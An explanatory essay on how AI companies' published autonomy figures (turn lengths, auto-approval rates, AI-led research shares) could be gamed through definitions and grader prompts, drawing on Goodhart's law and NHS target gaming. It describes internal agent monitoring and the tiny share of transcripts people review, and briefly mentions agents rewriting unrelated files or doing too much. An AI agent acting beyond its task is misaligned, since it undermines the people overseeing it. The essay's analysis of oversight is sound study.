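# How published statistics on AI autonomy can be gamed, and how to design ones that resist it

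## What AI companies publish about autonomy

An autonomy indicator is a published figure meant to show how far an AI system acts without human direction or oversight. Examples include how long a system works before it stops and the share of a company's research that AI leads. Anthropic and OpenAI published several of these indicators in 2026, saying they wanted to show the public how quickly AI is taking over the work of building AI.

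Once regulators, investors or the public react to a figure, the company that publishes it has a reason to improve it, and changing a definition is often easier than changing how a system behaves. *Gaming* means improving a reported figure without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. There is no documented case of an AI company gaming an autonomy figure, but companies have the opportunity because they choose nearly all the definitions behind the figures they publish.

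### One coding task

An *agent* is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop that charges sales tax twice. The agent opens the checkout file, runs the tests, edits a line and runs the tests again. Each of those actions is a *tool call*. After four minutes the agent stops to ask whether it should also correct old invoices. That question ends the first *turn*, the time from when an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The programmer says yes, and a second turn begins. Two minutes later the programmer notices the agent rewriting an unrelated file and interrupts it. In a third turn, which lasts twelve minutes, the agent finishes the checkout repair.

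The three turns form one *session*, a series of turns that the product records as one unit of use. The next morning the programmer opens a new session and has the agent correct the invoices, which takes a single turn of 22 minutes. Both sessions belong to one *run*, which is all the work an agent does towards one goal, however many sessions record it. The programmer confirms every tool call by hand on the first day, then on the second switches on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets an agent act without asking a person to confirm each action.

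Several correct statistics can describe how autonomous an agent was. The median turn lasted eight minutes, the longest turn 22 minutes, and the run 40 minutes. The programmer interrupted one turn in four. Auto-approve covered half of the sessions, a quarter of the turns, and 55% of the working time.

To publish one of these figures, a company has to choose a unit, a classifier and a scope, and for a share it also needs a numerator and a denominator. The unit may be a tool call, a turn, a session or a whole task. The classifier is the rule, person or AI model that decides what kind of unit each one is. The numerator counts the units of the kind in question, and the denominator counts the units they are compared with. The scope is the products, users, tasks and dates covered. For the auto-approve figure, the classifier can be a simple log of the setting. But whether an AI "led" a piece of research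 is a matter of judgement, and with thousands of tasks to sort, Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI models to make that kind of judgement.

### How long agents work and how often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, is a main public source on how long AI agents work. Anthropic timed turns in interactive use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Anthropic gave more prominence to the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, which rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

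Nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. Anthropic looks at the extreme because the longest turns show the most ambitious uses, which seems right. Still, someone who hears only that Claude Code's working time nearly doubled will picture something very different from a typical turn of 45 seconds. The extreme figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the user base, which had doubled in about a month, changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from the holidays to more tightly bounded work. Either explanation would lower the figure without anyone trusting the agent less on a given task.

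Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. For example, one of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with the same human involvement. Subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts so that several pieces of work can go on at once, also shorten turns, while harder tasks lengthen them. A more cautious agent will have shorter turns because it stops more often to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

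Turn length is easy to confuse with another measure counted in hours. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate uses human working time to measure a task's difficulty, whereas Claude Code's 45 minutes are elapsed time. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, although it takes them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. Its better evidence for that is that turn length rose smoothly, when it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone had driven the rise.

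The same study measured how people supervise Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Among users with fewer than 50 previous sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% among users with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

More auto-approval suggests more autonomy and more interruption suggests less, but Anthropic explains both as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but users interrupt for different reasons. When Anthropic had Claude classify them, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing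 too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. A rising interruption rate could therefore reflect closer supervision, impatience or harder tasks, and probably reflects some of each.

All of this concerns one product. Other companies' agents use Anthropic's models through its public API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Anthropic cannot reliably group these requests into sessions, so it analyzed individual tool calls instead and used each call's context to estimate, among other things, whether a human was in the loop.

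*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) groups the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would need to do them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

On 18 November, OpenAI published newer estimates in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

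The September and November figures can't be read as a trend because their denominators differ. The September figure is a share of successful tasks, and the November figure is a share of all tasks in the band. If agents attempt 100 tasks in a month, succeed at 60 and complete 24 of those without help, the September measure gives 40% and the November measure gives 24%.

Success rates also varied by kind of work, from an estimated 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) down to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. An average over all tasks therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Figures also quickly lose their scope when others quote them. The technology news site TechRadar, in the summary line of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), gave 46% as the rate for "multi-hour research jobs", but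 the rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

### How much of the research AI does

Turn lengths and interruptions describe how a person and an agent share work. In autumn 2026 both companies also tried to measure how much of their own research and development (R&D) AI had taken over entirely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, includes an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people use no AI on a task, to AL5, where AI does the task autonomously.

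Most of the weight falls on two intermediate levels, AL3 and AL4. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines both. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct the course and approve the result.

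According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and separate Claude graders assigned the automation levels. In the terms above, the unit is a kind of task, the classifier is Claude, and the scope is the research documented in Anthropic's records.

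As of August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work. It was at the "collaborates" level or higher in over 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. IT之家 and Pistillo and colleagues put the share Claude led at under 1% in February, while KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, puts it at 1% in March. Either way, the increase took about half a year.

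A person still supervises and approves work at AL4, though the 26% is easy to misread as work done without people. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, so more than 64% is at AL3 ("collaborates"), one level below. Much therefore depends on where the graders draw the line between collaborating and leading, and on how well they agree with human judges about it.

Anthropic published measures of oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Automated checks screened every action before it took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second layer of monitors reviewed what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Since the flags amount to one or two in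 every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read at most one in a million. One could truthfully report that Anthropic's systems check every action or that its staff look at almost none, so a reader needs both the automated and the human review figures.

OpenAI's headline measure is the agent workday. The company adds up the time its agents spend running, divides by a standard eight-hour day and compares the result with the workdays of its research staff. Before June 2026, the agents' total was below the staff's. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report 5.7 from the November post. That is nearly 46 hours of agent time per researcher per day.

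The ratio shows how much machine labour there is per researcher. It is a weaker measure of independence, because six agents that need directions every few minutes produce the same number as six that work alone until evening. The ratio also depends on whether idle time is counted. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, a count that includes the waiting is five times as high as one that excludes it. The definition of "researcher" matters too. OpenAI's covers any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

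OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced, using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, which supplied Anthropic's scale. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of that text. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic reports automation levels, while OpenAI reports success rates by type of task and no automation levels.

Simpler measures are nearing their maximum. More than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase now comes from Claude, and a share that high can show little further change. Pistillo and colleagues consider such figures saturated or soon to be. OpenAI's methods appendix describes measures such as the volume of code as easy to gather but hard to interpret, because their relation to research progress is uncertain.

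### Who requires the figures and who checks them

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies have published much more since then, but in November Pistillo and colleagues found that they still disclose such information "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics".

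Between them, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, and New York's law require developers of the most capable models to produce safety frameworks, transparency reports and safety and security protocols. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models have committed to share safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information on how much of their AI research companies have delegated to agents. Model reports do not provide this information either, because each covers a single model at its public release and leaves out how the company organises its own research.

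Outside checking is at an early stage. The most extensive attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up rival developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that redactions had been made. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions but retrace only part of its reasoning. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety dropped out of the assessment midway. Anthropic itself reports that safety used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access like that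 of its internal risk teams, to monitor key metrics such as those it published in September.

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. The California Government Operations Agency has made a more detailed recommendation for mandatory reporting along the lines of Anthropic's automation levels. If the state adopted the recommendation, companies would have to report to a regulator a percentage that Anthropic now publishes voluntarily.

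## Why a figure can stop tracking autonomy once people act on it

A percentage that a company must report to a regulator can lead to inspections or restrictions, and the company knows this when it compiles the number. Economists and social scientists have described the effects of this kind of pressure since the 1970s. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Goodhart (2006) repeated the wording, by then known as *Goodhart's law*.

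The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about government programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Under Goodhart's law, a statistic loses its meaning once people target it, and Campbell's law adds that the activity it measures can suffer too. Suppose a regulator starts to favour companies whose staff approve a large share of their agents' actions. Companies will ask staff for more approvals, so a high approval rate will become a weaker sign of close supervision, as in Goodhart's law. Reviewers who now face hundreds of extra prompts a day may also miss an important one, which would make supervision itself worse,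 as in Campbell's law.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates a goal, which a regulator cares about but cannot observe directly, from a metric, which it can observe. The paper describes four ways that pressure on the metric breaks its relationship with the goal. For an autonomy indicator, the goal concerns how independently agents actually work, and the metric is the published figure.

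*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects extreme values of the metric also selects extreme noise. Suppose a regulator exempts products in which agents lead no more than 20% of tasks. The true shares average 30% across all products, and the true shares and random errors follow bell curves of equal width. A product that reports 20% then has a true share of 25% on average, because half of its distance from the average is measurement error. Some error is always present. When Anthropic had a model label Claude Code sessions by type of work, automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That agreement is good, but up to one in ten of those labels is still in doubt. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with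 any inexact metric.

Code volume illustrates *extremal* Goodhart, in which a metric moves far outside the range where people learned what it meant. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, on the assumption that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Kwa's assumption could fail once agents write most of the lines, because they can easily produce long-winded code.

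In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a figure and what it is meant to measure. Experienced Claude Code users turn on auto-approve about twice as often as beginners, so the share of sessions on auto-approve probably partly reflects trust. If a regulator banned the setting, the share would drop to zero. Users who trusted the agent would still trust it, and many would approve each action without reading it. The share would no longer measure trust, even though every company had obeyed the rule.

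The fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires a second actor whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form of it with a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras. Similarly, if a regulator rewarded a high rate of human intervention, a company could have staff pause and restart each agent once an hour, and each pause would count as an intervention.

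Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to work against the regulator's purpose, and even then nobody has to lie, since the hourly pauses really happen. The other three can make a figure misleading while everyone acts in good faith. A gap between an autonomy indicator and the behaviour it is meant to measure is therefore poor evidence of gaming on its own.

### Three responses to being watched

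Suppose a regulator announces inspections for any coding agent whose median turn lasts more than ten minutes, and one company's agent has a median of 14 minutes. The company could make the agent stop and ask before it deletes data or edits files outside its task. Turns would then get shorter because people were making more of the decisions. It could instead make the agent pause every nine minutes to ask whether to continue, which users would soon approve without thinking. Or it could leave the agent unchanged and redefine a turn as ending whenever the agent starts a new subtask.

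All three changes could bring the published median to nine minutes. Stopping before risky actions does make the product less autonomous. The other two changes are gaming. The nine-minute pause changes the product only in a way that moves the figure, and the new definition of a turn, which is definitional gaming, changes only the figure.

When Anthropic published its measurements in September, it wrote that it "would expect these numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". It meant a shift caused by real change. If companies agreed to slow down, as its chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed, agents might do less of the research or get a different share of the computing power, and the figures should change accordingly.

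Definitions also change for ordinary reasons. Anthropic (2026) changed the data pipeline for its Economic Index, a series on how people use its models, and added a new classifier because, it said, chat transcripts no longer fully captured that use. It disclosed the changes in the report. If a company never updated its definitions, it would eventually be measuring a product that no longer existed, so a changed definition is suspicious mainly when the company hides the change or when the change moves a sensitive figure in the company's favor.

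### Pressure in both directions

Whether a company benefits from reporting more or less autonomy depends on who reads the figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and suggests that policymakers could use such data to decide on reporting requirements, minimum levels of human involvement and regulatory thresholds. Those are "control purposes" in Goodhart's sense. A company that expects a threshold has a reason to report less autonomy, and so does one whose customers worry about agents acting unsupervised.

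Investors and buyers of agents push the other way. Someone who pays for an agent wants it to finish work without help, and an investor may read a rising share of AI-led research as a sign that a company is pulling ahead. The same statements often reach both policymakers and investors. In early June 2026 Anthropic published a post on AI that builds AI and, as Fortune (2026) reported, supported a pause in development if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Days earlier, it had confidentially filed for a share listing. Quartz (2026) put its valuation in the latest funding round at $965 billion.

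The pressures to understate and overstate autonomy could cancel out if each company published a single number, but a company can choose which number to show to whom. It could tell a regulator that people sign off on every release and tell buyers that its agents work through the night unattended, and both statements could be accurate.

### How much of a reported drop is real

A small model shows how the costs of real change and relabelling determine the mix. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let T be the true starting level of autonomy, in percentage points, *a* the real reduction a company makes, and *g* the reduction it gets by relabelling. The public sees

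reported level = T − a − g

The company gains *b* for every point by which the reported level falls. Real reduction costs it c_a·a²/2, in engineering time and in customers who wanted a more independent agent. Relabelling costs c_g·g²/2, in staff time and in the risk of exposure. The squares mean that each further point costs more than the last. The company therefore maximises

b(a + g) − c_a·a²/2 − c_g·g²/2

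One more point of real reduction earns the company b and costs it c_a·a, so it stops when the two are equal, at a = b/c_a. The same reasoning for relabelling gives g = b/c_g. Relabelling therefore makes up c_a/(c_a + c_g) of the reported drop, which is 90% if real change is nine times as costly as relabelling.

Suppose the true level of autonomy starts at *T* = 40%, the reward for lowering the reported figure is *b* = 9, and the cost parameters for real cuts and relabelling are *c_a* = 9 and *c_g* = 1. The company cuts real autonomy by one point and relabels nine, so it reports 30% when the true level is 39%. Doubling the reward to 18 gives a reported level of 20% and a true level of 38%. The larger reward produces some real change, but relabelling still accounts for 90% of the reported drop, because *b* cancels out of the ratio of relabelling to real cuts.

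Making relabelling harder can make the figure more accurate without making the product any less autonomous. If an auditor raises c_g from 1 to 9 while *b* stays at 9, the company reports 38% and the true level is 39%, the same as before the audit. But the audit makes it worthwhile for the regulator to raise the reward. To get the original ten-point drop, it now has to set *b* at 45, and five of those ten points are real.

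The model is related to, but simpler than, one that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 about how people respond to targets that leave out important parts of their job, as when a teacher is judged on exam results. According to the summary in Bevan and Hood's *What's measured is what matters* (2006), neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones gives an outcome free of significant distortion. Holmström and Milgrom also let tasks compete for the same person's attention, which the model above leaves out. At an AI company, the engineers who could build better stopping points might also maintain the classifier, and then every hour they spent on the figure would leave an hour less for real change.

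### What happened with English health targets

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a well-studied case of organisations reporting on themselves under pressure. From 2001 the Department of Health published yearly star ratings for NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, and managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland published no such ratings, so they serve as a rough comparison.

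Reported performance in England improved greatly. At the end of March 2003, almost no patient there had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Some of the improvement was probably real. Nicholas Timmins, in a passage quoted by the LSE, wrote that waiting times in England "duly fell, sharply and steadily". But Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. They looked for three kinds of gaming that researchers had documented in Soviet industry.

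*Ratchet effects* arise when next year's target depends on this year's performance, so managers avoid doing too well. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". One study found clear ratchet effects in the NHS cost targets of the 1990s. An AI company that could safely cut the auto-approved share of its work from 30% to 15% would have a similar reason to stop at 28% if it expected the regulator to make whatever level it reached the next ceiling.

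Under *threshold effects*, performance moves towards the target from both above and below. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and they aimed to meet that level without exceeding it. There were strong allegations that some trusts met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which left rural patients waiting longer. Under an autonomy ceiling of 30%, a cautious company at 12% might similarly treat the limit as permission to rise to 29%. Bevan and Hood point out that uniform targets weaken ratchet effects but strengthen threshold effects, while targets based on each organisation's past performance do the reverse.

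*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of something nobody counts. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

Some trusts changed the record instead. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also defined life-threatening calls differently, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting the trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. The four-hour limit on emergency-department stays also led to gaming.

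Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. The Audit Commission's spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, so a wrong figure was usually not a sign of fraud.

Bevan and Hood also point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, an overseer can't tell from the report whether all is well or whether the organisation has let unmeasured work slide, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or manipulated the data. They also fear that gaming spreads, because published rankings show honest organisations that their honesty puts them at a disadvantage. An AI company that counted every unattended hour would face the same problem next to a competitor with a more generous definition.

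### Evidence about AI companies

There is no publicly documented case of an AI company gaming an autonomy figure, only disagreement about measurement. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the sample size, framing and level of detail of a staff survey that the company had used as evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up staff by a factor of about 1.55, far below the fourfold gain in the title. Experts can disagree this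 much because the quantity is uncertain, even if nobody has manipulated the figure.

The absence of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because AI autonomy figures have had little of the scrutiny that exposed gaming in the NHS. Inspections, spot checks and parliamentary inquiries brought that gaming to light. When the National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, five of the cases had emerged only after pressure from outsiders. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence in October, reported that much of the evidence the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

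There is also an innocent reason to expect few cases so far. The indicators are new, companies publish them voluntarily, and no penalty yet depends on them, so *b* in the model above is still small.

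## Relabelling delegated work as collaboration

If a penalty ever depends on an autonomy figure, the easiest figures to manipulate will probably be those based on labels. Turn length is measured with a clock, but the share of work that AI "leads" depends on thousands of judgements about what a person and an agent did together, and a company can change that share by judging the close cases differently. If a regulator discourages delegation, the company can simply label some delegated tasks as collaboration, and it may be able to defend each label.

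### From a work log to a label

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the error rate in a training run has jumped and asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the logs, suggests three possible causes and recommends checking the second. The engineer agrees. The agent runs an experiment that confirms the cause, then writes a fix. The engineer asks for a smaller change to one setting, then accepts the result.

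Before this job can count towards a statistic, someone has to divide the company's records into tasks and decide which to include. A grader, usually an AI model, then receives a record of the task, a rubric defining the levels, and a prompt explaining how to apply it. The grader assigns a level or reports that the record doesn't contain enough information to choose one. The company then counts the grader's answers.

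The rubric for the scale from AL0 to AL5 comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research. (O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks.) At AL3 the "human still makes calls and stitches things together", whereas at AL4 the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Under this wording, the engineer's agreement to check the second cause could be making a call or approving an output, and asking for a smaller change could be a decision or a course correction. Epoch AI, which rated more than sixty tasks on this scale, calls the exercise "quite subjective".

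A stricter or looser definition can change a statistic greatly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions by people whom the classifier rated as novices at their task, 15% achieved "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, and 77% achieved at least partial success, which did not require such evidence.

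The classifier's prompt can determine how cases are labelled when the rubric is ambiguous. For the same study, Anthropic also had a classifier infer each user's occupation, and told it not to treat the act of coding as evidence of a coding profession. A lawyer who builds a script to check contracts therefore counts under legal occupations. The instruction is sensible, and Anthropic published it, but it shows that one line in a prompt can reclassify a whole group of cases. An instruction to choose the lower automation level when in doubt would likewise shift the doubtful cases to that level.

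Some records don't show who did what. The occupation classifier found enough evidence in only about 70% of sessions, and Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal when it analysed success. Leaving out unclear cases is normal, but it can shrink the numerator proportionally more than the denominator. Suppose 260 of 1,000 tasks are at AL4. If the grader finds the evidence for 50 of them too thin and the company drops them, the share falls from 26% to 22% (210 of 950).

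The label also depends on which parts of the task the grader reads. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each Claude Code session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A grader that reads mainly the opening messages will therefore tend to see more human control than one that reads mainly the tool calls. Summaries can also mislead, because an engineer who writes "found the cause of the jump and fixed it" in a chat channel may not mention the agent at all.

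### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index has used labels of this kind since its first report, in February 2025. A classifier assigns each conversation with Claude to one of five interaction types, which Anthropic groups as automation or augmentation. Automation covers *directive* use, where the user hands over a whole task, and the *feedback loop*, where the user sends back results or short corrections until the output is right. Augmentation covers *task iteration*, where the user and Claude develop a piece of work together, *learning*, where the user wants an explanation, and *validation*, where the user asks Claude to check work already done.

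The difficult distinction is between feedback loops, which count as automation, and task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which is a feedback loop. If the user also asks for a less apologetic second paragraph and suggests a first line, the conversation starts to look like task iteration, even though both conversations might have three messages from the user.

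The first report classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. By the September 2025 report, automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, the chat product, at about 49% to 47%. Among business customers who reached Claude through the API, Anthropic classed 77% of uses as automation. In November 2025, augmentation again exceeded automation on Claude.ai, at 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features, including persistent memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work alongside the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which covers one week in February, found that augmentation had risen slightly on both Claude.ai and the API.

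The early and later shares aren't strictly comparable. The first pair adds up to 100% and the November pair to 97%, so Anthropic has presumably changed how it handles conversations that fit neither category. The main text of the June 2026 report gives no overall split. Anthropic still uses the automation share to compare groups of survey respondents, but it rates autonomy on a new scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and it now samples conversations continuously instead of over seven days for each report. The new scale shows differences that the two categories would blur. Claude Code conversations score 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, and about two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. But Anthropic would need to run the old classifier on the new conversations to show whether automation has overtaken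 augmentation again.

### How well the R&D Automation Index's raters agree

Claude assigned the levels in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and Anthropic had staff rate tasks too, to check the grading. Anthropic reports that Claude and staff chose the same level 59% of the time, compared with 35% for pairs of staff. Claude and staff were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

Staff agreed with Claude more often than with one another, which can happen if people's ratings scatter around a middle level and Claude picks the middle. When one colleague chooses AL3 and another chooses AL4, they don't match, but a grader that chooses AL3 matches one of them. The 59% is therefore decent evidence that Claude is not an eccentric grader. But colleagues who know the work disagree about the level two times in three, so the figure is poor evidence that the tasks have a correct one.

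The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the headline share depends on the line between AL3 and AL4, and a grader could put every borderline task on the wrong side of that line and still be within one level. In August, more than 64% of Anthropic's measured work was at AL3 and 26% at AL4. A grader that answered "AL3" every time would report that AI led none of the work. If staff labels have roughly that distribution, it would still match staff exactly on more than 64% of tasks, compared with Claude's 59%, and come within one level on at least 90%.

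### Eighty borderline tasks

A hypothetical company has 1,000 research tasks, 260 of them at AL4. In 80 of those 260, as in the training-run job, the agent proposed options and a person picked one. The company then adds a sentence to its grader's prompt to say that a person who chooses between an agent's proposals makes the decision. The grader now puts those 80 tasks at AL3.

| Level | Tasks before | Tasks after |
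|---|---|---|
| AL4, AI leads | 260 | 180 |
| AL3, AI collaborates | 650 | 730 |
| AL2 or below | 90 | 90 |
| AL3 or above | 910 | 910 |

The headline figure drops from 26% to 18% and the share at AL3 or above stays at 91%, although the agents behave exactly as before. The old and new labels match on 920 of the 1,000 tasks and differ by one level on the other 80, so the change looks trivial by the usual agreement statistics, even though it removes almost a third of the tasks counted as AI-led. A company that wanted to impress investors could instead label 80 borderline AL3 tasks as AL4 and report 34%.

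The new sentence isn't dishonest in itself, and some people would think it the better reading of "makes calls". The company would be gaming the statistic if it presented the drop to 18% as a drop in autonomy. Publishing 26% under the old prompt next to 18% under the new one would mislead nobody.

### Employers and AI providers that classify themselves

New York City has run something close to this experiment with hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the result and notify applicants. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other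 conclusions, including a person's. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, noted that the city's first version covered most such tools and that the city changed the scope late in the drafting.

An employer whose recruiters look at the score "among other things" can conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and nobody else has to confirm this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 published audits (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that a person makes the decision and the software only helps. An outsider can't tell either kind from an employer that ignores the law, and the study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Hilke Schellmann,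 a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the low numbers didn't surprise her, because employers have "such a wide discretion".

The incentives to comply were also weak. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) gives the penalties as $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, which for a large employer is less than the likely cost of publishing an unflattering audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17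 potential cases among the same 32. Neither group of reviewers had a stake in the companies' success, but their counts differed widely, as did the ratings Anthropic's staff gave to the same work.

The European Union's AI Act also lets companies judge themselves, but requires them to leave a record. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, that carry heavy obligations. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Someone could consider much of the software that sorts job applications "preparatory."

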